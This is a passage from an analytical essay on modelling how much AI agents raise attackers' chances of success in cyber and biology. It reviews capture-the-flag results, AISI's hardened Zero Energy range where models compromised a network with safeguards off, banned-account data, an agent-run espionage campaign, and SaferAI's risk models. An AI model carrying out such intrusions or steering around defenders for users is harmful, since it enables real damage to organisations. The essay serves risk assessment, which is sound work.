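With Opus 4.1, changing the agent raised the number of challenges solved from 2 to 10 of 17, a difference of 2.4 log odds. With Claude Code, changing the model raised it from 3 to 11, a difference of about 2.1. The two effects are about equally large here, though 17 challenges give only rough estimates. A value of a estimated with one agent can therefore be badly wrong for another agent running the same model. Better tools helped less with the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the model sets the upper limit on performance.

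The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, compared with 24 for the contest, and used less than $100 in model charges. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have placed third. Some of the human teams may have worked without the assistant, since only 41 of the 95 contestants were in the study. But Tang and colleagues attribute many of the participants' failures to poor prompts and missing context, which an agent avoids by writing its own prompts. In the chat logs, people with a lot of AI experience succeeded at 62% of their tasks and less experienced people at 27%, a gap of about 1.5 log odds. An agent working alone has no user whose experience could make that difference. On many of the written biology tests, the models also outscored the novices who used them.

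The agents' advantage depended on the kind of challenge. On one logic challenge, about 92% of the agent configurations succeeded, compared with 44% of the human teams. In reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), the agents' average solve rate was about 10 percentage points below the humans'. A joint model would therefore have to reduce the weight on attacker skill at a different level of AI ability for each kind of task.

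### A hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models received an objective and no human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

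With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%. Even then, a skilled user could add at most 22 percentage points on this network. One company's models went from no successes to succeeding in every run, so success rates might not rise slowly enough to give much warning.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models skip an early stage of the attack. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and says that a person steering the agent might improve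 the results. The runs therefore give a good estimate of p_AI for one network but no direct estimate of the weight on user skill.

### Does skill still separate real attackers?

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person posed, 35 for what the model could contribute and 30 for impact. Technical sophistication, one of four parts of the threat component, had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how well someone sets up an AI to chain the stages of an attack, now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers better than technical skill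 does.

That correlation is weaker evidence against the importance of user skill than it seems. The joint model predicts whether an attempt succeeds, but Guru and colleagues say their scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether it will succeed. They also had Claude grade sophistication from each person's prompts and use of tools, so the grade mixes the person's unaided skill, h, with their collaborative ability, κ, and perhaps with the AI's own work. If half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.56 would be measured as 0.28.

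Selection could also hide a link between skill and harm. Suppose Anthropic tends to catch people who are either very skilled or doing very harmful things. Most of the low-skill accounts it bans will then have been caught because of the harm, so the correlation between skill and harm will be lower among banned accounts than among attackers in general. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided a ban or used other models.

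Guru and colleagues add that leaving sophistication out of the score hardly changes the ranking of the accounts (rank correlation 0.96). But sophistication is only a small part of the summed score, so removing it would leave the ranking much the same however strongly skill was related to harm.

These people's use of AI suggests that most had not handed whole attacks over to it. Although 80% used Claude Code, the most common activity was developing tools such as malware (69%), and only 6.5% used AI to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

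The clearest case of delegation was a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It is the only case that Guru and colleagues single out for the maximum score of 100. The attackers built a system in which Claude Code explored networks, exploited weaknesses and collected data largely by itself, while the attackers chose the strategy and directed the final removal of the data. They needed skill to set up the agent rather than to carry out the attack.

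Attackers may not need that skill for long if they can download a ready-made system. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes much of the change to widely available agent frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. It says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. Such attackers mainly gain speed, scale and lower costs, and a model of success on a single attempt would not measure most of these gains.

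### Where the user may still matter

The simulated targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include them. Defenders could make the user's skill matter again. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on an undefended network, and defenders then stop 70% of a novice's attacks but only 35% of a skilled user's, because the skilled user steers the agent around them. The novice would succeed 27% of the time and the skilled user 59%. An agent that learned to avoid detection by itself would close this gap.

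A skilled person can also help an agent that gets stuck. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to guide it with occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points and would have won the contest. In one case, a person with experience in reverse engineering stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that could not work in its environment, and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. In the rule where the user tries the agent first, this help is a fallback that works 40% of the time. That rate comes from only five challenges, however, and another unguided attempt might also have solved one of them.

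Harder targets leave more room for a skilled user to help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* took one of the two models that solved Zero Energy and tested it on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A good researcher working with the model might well do better, but this has to be tested, because a person can also make the results worse.

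In all these tests, someone else had chosen the target and defined success. A real attacker has to decide what to attack and whether the stolen data is what they wanted. Novices might do this badly, or they might ask the AI to do it. An agent also can't do manual laboratory work without a robot or another person. If AI did all the planning for a biology task, the weight on the user's knowledge could fall to zero while the weight on manual skill stayed at one. The joint model therefore needs a separate weight for each step and each kind of skill.

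### An experiment that would show it

To show that user skill no longer matters for a step, researchers would need novices and experts whose success rates on that step differ clearly without AI. Both groups would use the same agent and could intervene whenever they liked. The agent should succeed about half the time by itself, because the rules' predictions are too similar to distinguish easily when its success rate is near 100%. If skill no longer matters, both groups will also succeed about half the time. With about 190 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates would be roughly ±10 percentage points.

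When agents already complete a step almost every time, researchers could make it harder by limiting the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so a $168 limit would make about half of its runs fail. Equal results for both groups would then show that skill doesn't help even when money is short. If experts did better, their skill might only save money, and an attacker with enough money would not need it.

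Comparing both groups with the agent alone would also be informative. If experts beat the agent and novices only match it, skill still helps when the agent fails. If both groups do worse than the agent, human involvement is lowering the success rate, and the AI-alone rate is the better forecast for any attacker willing to let the agent work without intervening.

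## From fitted success rates to attack pathways

A joint response model predicts success on one task, but an attacker has to complete an attack pathway, the sequence of steps that leads to a given harm. An analyst could use the model to estimate the chance of success at each step, then multiply those chances along the pathway. Nobody appears to have done this with curves fitted to trial data. Published risk models do the same multiplication but take most of their numbers from expert judgement.

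### One success curve per step

Each step s needs its own difficulty and its own response to AI:

log odds of passing step s = h − bₛ + gₛ + λₛa + γₛh

The analyst puts the same user skill, h, and model ability, a, into every curve, converts each result to a chance, pₛ, and multiplies:

chance of completing the pathway = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each pₛ is the probability that someone who reaches step s passes it. If an agent can complete a step without a skilled user, the agent's own success rate replaces the curve.

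The table shows an invented pathway of four steps with difficulties of −2, −1, 0 and 1. AI adds 1 to everyone's log odds at every step, so γ is zero.

| User | Completes pathway without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (h = −2) | 0.08% | 1.2% | 1.1 | 15 | 2.7 |
| Skilled user (h = 0) | 8.7% | 30.7% | 22.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Expert (h = 2) | 60.2% | 81.8% | 21.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

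Although AI helps everyone equally at each step, novices gain most in log odds on the whole pathway because they have more steps at which they are likely to fail. An analyst who treated the pathway as a single task would estimate a γ of about −0.2. RAND's cyber trial measured completion of whole attack chains, so part of the gap between its novices and technical participants could have arisen this way. Fitting curves to single steps is safer, and a γ estimated from whole chains shouldn't be used in the curve for each step.

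### Multiply first, then average

Suppose a pathway has five steps, and attackers pass each one half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, while the other half pass 20% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%. But the skilled attackers complete the pathway 32.8% of the time and the others 0.03%, so the average completion rate is 16.4%, more than five times the 3.1% in the first case.

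The independent calculation fails because passing one step is evidence of ability. Of the attackers who pass the first step, 80% are able and, as a result, 68% pass the second. Among attackers who reach each of the last three steps, the pass rates are 76%, 79% and 80%. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the correct 16.4%. An analyst with a joint model can get the same answer by multiplying each attacker's success rates across the steps and then averaging over attackers.

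Averaging first also distorts uplift. If AI adds 1 to everyone's log odds at every step, the average chance of success per step rises from 50% to 66%. If the steps are then treated as independent, the chance of completing them all appears to rise from 3.1% to 12.5%, a ratio of 4. It actually rises from 16.4% to 32.7%, a ratio of 2. In this example, averaging first underestimates the risk and overestimates AI's proportional effect.

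The direction of the error depends on how attackers' skills are correlated. If half of the attackers were good at the first two steps and bad at the other three, and the rest were the reverse, only 1.3% would complete the pathway. The correlation between knowledge and manual skill therefore matters for a biology pathway, but it is unknown.

### One unknown model or many different attackers

The 16.4% can describe two different situations. Attackers may differ in skill, as above, or they may all be alike, with the analyst unsure whether the AI model they share gives them an 80% or a 20% chance of success at each step.

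If 100 attackers each try once, the expected number of successes is about 16 in both cases. When attackers differ, the number will usually fall between 9 and 24. When they all depend on the same uncertain model, it will either be around 33 or almost certainly be zero. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is nearly 100% when attackers differ and about 52% when they depend on the same model.

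Further testing of the AI model can show which of the two values is right, but it can't reduce the variation in skill among attackers. An analyst should therefore keep the two kinds of spread separate in a simulation. The outer loop draws one plausible set of values for the model's ability and the curves, and the inner loop draws many attackers and averages their chances of completing the pathway. The analyst should report the spread between the outer draws' averages as the uncertainty. As agents take over more steps, attackers' skills will matter less, and more of the spread will come from uncertainty about the AI model they share.

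### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most developed risk models of this kind come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine attack scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The harm is economic:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

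They classify attackers using RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC3 is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of a leading state. They divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

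In the worked example, an OC3 group uses ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, the group gains access 60% of the time and succeeds at each later step 50% to 90% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With ten such groups, 200 attempts per group each year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $102 million a year.

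To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cyber security experts what each number would become if a given benchmark problem were the hardest one the attacker's AI could solve. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and then answered again. They did this for only one scenario, and the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five invented experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

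The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the five technical steps they re-estimated. The shifts in log odds are new calculations.

| Step | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks | Shift, late-2025 AI | Shift, both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | 60% | 66% | 77% | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 76% | 82% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
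| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Encrypting data | 80% | 82% | 84% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Multiplying the most likely values across the whole attack gives a success probability of about 11% with late-2025 AI and 14% with the stronger AI. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. The simulation's 90% range for success with late-2025 AI is 0.4% to 15%, and its range for annual damage is about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

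A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, connects the benchmark results to each step. This handles some of the dependence between steps, because a better model raises the chance of success at every step. Murray and colleagues also ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. That works if the experts remember that an attacker at step four has already passed steps one to three. In the five-step example, an expert who considered only the previous step would use 68% for each of the last four steps and get an overall chance of 10.7% instead of 16.4%.

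The network has no variable for differences in skill between attackers at the same level. In discussion, some of the experts thought AI might help weaker OC3 groups but not stronger ones. They also pointed out that eight brokers account for 80% of the listings for stolen access. If a few skilled groups make most of the attempts, the average over attackers should give those groups more weight. SaferAI acknowledges in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that its models treat risk factors as independent, and that it has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

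Its measure of model ability is also much cruder than an IRT estimate. Murray and colleagues ranked the problems in one benchmark, BountyBench, from 1 (easiest) to 47. The best agent at the time solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 problems, because the numbers 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. The agent had solved only two of those 14. An IRT model would estimate ability from all the results together, and the analyst would see from such a strange pattern that the ranking did not fit.

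### Attacker skill and the missing comparison

SaferAI's models represent skill through the choice of attacker level rather than a skill parameter, h. That choice determines the baseline success rates, the number of attackers and the kind of target. A 60% chance of gaining access corresponds to a skill 0.41 above the difficulty of that step, but an analyst who wanted the success rate for a weaker group attacking the same firms would need a new estimate.

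The results by attacker level, with late-2025 AI, were:

| Level | Scenarios | Expected damage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Rose, by the most of any scenario | Rose |
| OC2 | Data breach; selling access | Rose in both | Rose for selling access only |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small and large firms | Rose, except for ransomware against large firms | Rose in all three |
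| OC4 | Sabotage of small and large infrastructure | Rose in both | Rose in both |
| OC5 | Espionage | Fell | Did not rise |

Murray and colleagues found no clear trend with attacker level. The fall for OC5 may not be real. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would cause friction and mislead operators, but accepted that a group this capable could limit these problems. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even when the most likely value stays the same. Late-2025 AI is also well behind today's. The models' estimate of OC5's chance of success is about the same with AI that solves both benchmarks as with late-2025 AI.

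None of this estimates γ. No two scenarios have different attackers and the same target, though some have the same attacker and targets of different sizes. OC1's large uplift could come from the attackers' low skill or from AI being good at writing phishing emails. A joint model fitted to results from people of different skill levels attempting the same steps would separate these explanations.

### Estimates that trials could replace

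In the ransomware scenario, experts re-estimated ten numbers. Five are for the technical steps in the table above, and trials could replace these estimates by having people attempt each step on a simulated network with and without AI. The trials would measure both baseline success and uplift, but only for the skill levels and defences included. The other five are the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that a victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Trials can provide little evidence about these, though measuring speed might help estimate attempts per year.

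Even a perfect success curve would therefore leave much of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues made three calculations of attempts per year, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. They also note that no one can run a realistic trial of OC5 attackers against espionage targets.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that SaferAI relies on benchmarks because trials are expensive and their results soon go out of date. A joint model partly addresses these problems, because it uses λ to extend a trial's result to models that nobody has tested with people. It would still need new trials when people change how they use AI, as they did when they moved from chatbots to agents.

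Success curves could also supply numbers that other risk models take as assumptions. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading malware that destroys data, and includes a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the hardest component. In a small pilot survey, that assumption roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. A joint model could estimate how much AI would have to help attackers for the share to reach a quarter. For example, if these attackers' skills average 2 units below the component's difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1, and being able to build it means succeeding at least half the time, about 2% can do so unaided. AI would have to add 1.3 to every attacker's log odds of success to raise that share to 25%.

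### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Expert estimates need checking against outcomes. The Active Site laboratory trial, in which novices worked for eight weeks with or without AI, allows one such check. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

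| | Internet only | With AI | Implied shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.25 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. The forecast of 12% is harder to reject, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. The trial also doesn't firmly rule out the forecast effect of AI, because a shift of 1.0 is just inside the trial's interval (−1.6 to 1.1).

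Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of the success rates. However, the virologists' medians imply the smallest effect of AI, which is closest to the observed one. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a task is and still estimate uplift relatively well. For a pathway model, this favours measuring the baseline directly and asking experts only how much AI shifts it. The comparison is rough because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the difference between two median forecasts isn't the median forecast of the difference.

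If an analyst entered 27% for a stage that people with AI complete 5.2% of the time, the result for the whole pathway would be about five times too high. One reader of SaferAI's post proposes asking experts for the total risk directly, since they could then allow for effects that a rigid model leaves out. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate estimates show where experts disagree. SaferAI hasn't compared the two methods on its own scenarios.

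*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports an earlier check of expert review that was more encouraging but very small. The researchers secretly altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer could spot wrong numbers, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

### From laboratory uplift to outbreaks

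The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, including one from an accidental release, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

They also considered hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, the median chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate therefore slightly more than doubled the median outbreak risk. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

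These answers lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk = 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate with AI

At a success rate of 5%, the formula gives a risk of 0.3%. About two-thirds of that risk doesn't depend on novices' success, which makes sense if it comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled. The slope reflects more than the danger from novices, because a high success rate in a trial would also be evidence that AI had become more useful to experts.

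Parry and colleagues report median forecasts of 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures may well be too low, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants.

### Volunteers and real attackers

People who volunteer for trials differ from attackers in skill, motivation and willingness to break the law. A joint model can correct for skill by using an attacker's h instead of the volunteers' average, but this requires placing attackers on the same scale as the volunteers. RAND's levels describe budgets and experience, not test results. Researchers could link a level to the scale by giving a trial's tasks to security professionals whose experience matches that level.

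Motivated attackers also keep trying. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with chance p, and each failure leads to detection with chance d, which ends the attack. Someone who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with chance

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.3, retrying raises the chance of success from 20% to 45%. If AI raises p to 0.4, the chance with retries becomes 69%. A trial that allowed only one try would have measured a gain of 20 percentage points instead of 24, and the difference would grow if AI also helped people avoid detection.

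Repeating a whole attack raises the chance of success less than the average success rate suggests, because an attacker's skill doesn't change between attempts. In the five-step example, where the average success rate is 16.4%, the able half of attackers would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts and the other half would almost certainly fail, so the average chance of at least one success is 49%. Treating the attempts as independent, each with a 16.4% chance of success, would give 83%. Attackers who learn from their failures would do better than 49%.

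Teams can divide the steps. Someone who passes each of three steps 80% of the time and each of two others 20% of the time completes the five-step pathway about 2% of the time. With a partner who passes each of those two steps 80% of the time, the rate is about 33%. If AI raised the success rate on each weak step to 60%, the lone attacker would go from about 2% to 18%, while the pair might gain nothing because it had no weak steps. Trials of people working alone can therefore understate attackers' success and overstate what AI adds to it.

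Buying help has a similar effect. Ransomware groups can rent malware and buy stolen access, so for some steps the right baseline is the success rate of the best service an attacker can afford. A trial that compares AI with the internet alone omits these services. Murray and colleagues' experts also noted that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware scheme isn't technical.

There is also disagreement about which attackers to study. Skilled people may benefit from a new model before novices do, and some past attackers had scientific training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. But there are many more novices. In the four-step example, AI adds 22 percentage points to the skilled user's chance of success and 1.1 to the novice's, so novices account for more of the extra successes only if they outnumber skilled attackers by more than 20 to 1.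 That threshold depends on the pathway, and whether novices exceed it depends on how many people in each group would try. Trials limited to novices can't measure how much AI helps skilled users, which this comparison requires.

### Incentives, detection and access

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that test scores leave out most of what determines harm. Whether attackers adopt a tool depends on its cost, the scale it allows, how easy it is to use and whether it helps them avoid defences. Their main example is phishing. AI could already write convincing emails when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group saw phishing attacks fall sharply that year, when a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that writing emails wasn't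 what limited attackers.

Scammers may not want convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that obvious scams save scammers effort because only the most gullible people reply. If so, a trial that scored how persuasive the emails were would measure the wrong task, even if its success curve fit the data well.

These are good reasons not to treat a success curve as a complete risk estimate, but they count less against fitting one, because a pathway model can account separately for the number of attackers and their attempts. It can include detection as a step or, as above, as a limit on retries. The evidence on adoption has also changed since that paper appeared in January 2025. Murray and colleagues cite cases reported later that year in which AI gave attackers meaningful help.

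The analysis also needs a separate term for access to the AI. In the earlier pilot study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, and the nine scenarios make the same assumption. If safeguards stop some attackers from using the AI, the success rate with AI applies only to those who get past the safeguards, and the unaided rate applies to the rest. Results from a trial run with safeguards on already include the effect of refusals, so reducing the success rate again would count refusals twice.

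The factors also affect one another, which is the harder problem. If AI doubles the chance of success, attacks become more profitable and more people may try them. If attempts also rose by half, the number of successes would triple. Defenders may respond by spending more, which lowers the success curve again. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, and a joint response model fitted to a trial would do the same unless the trial varied the defences too.
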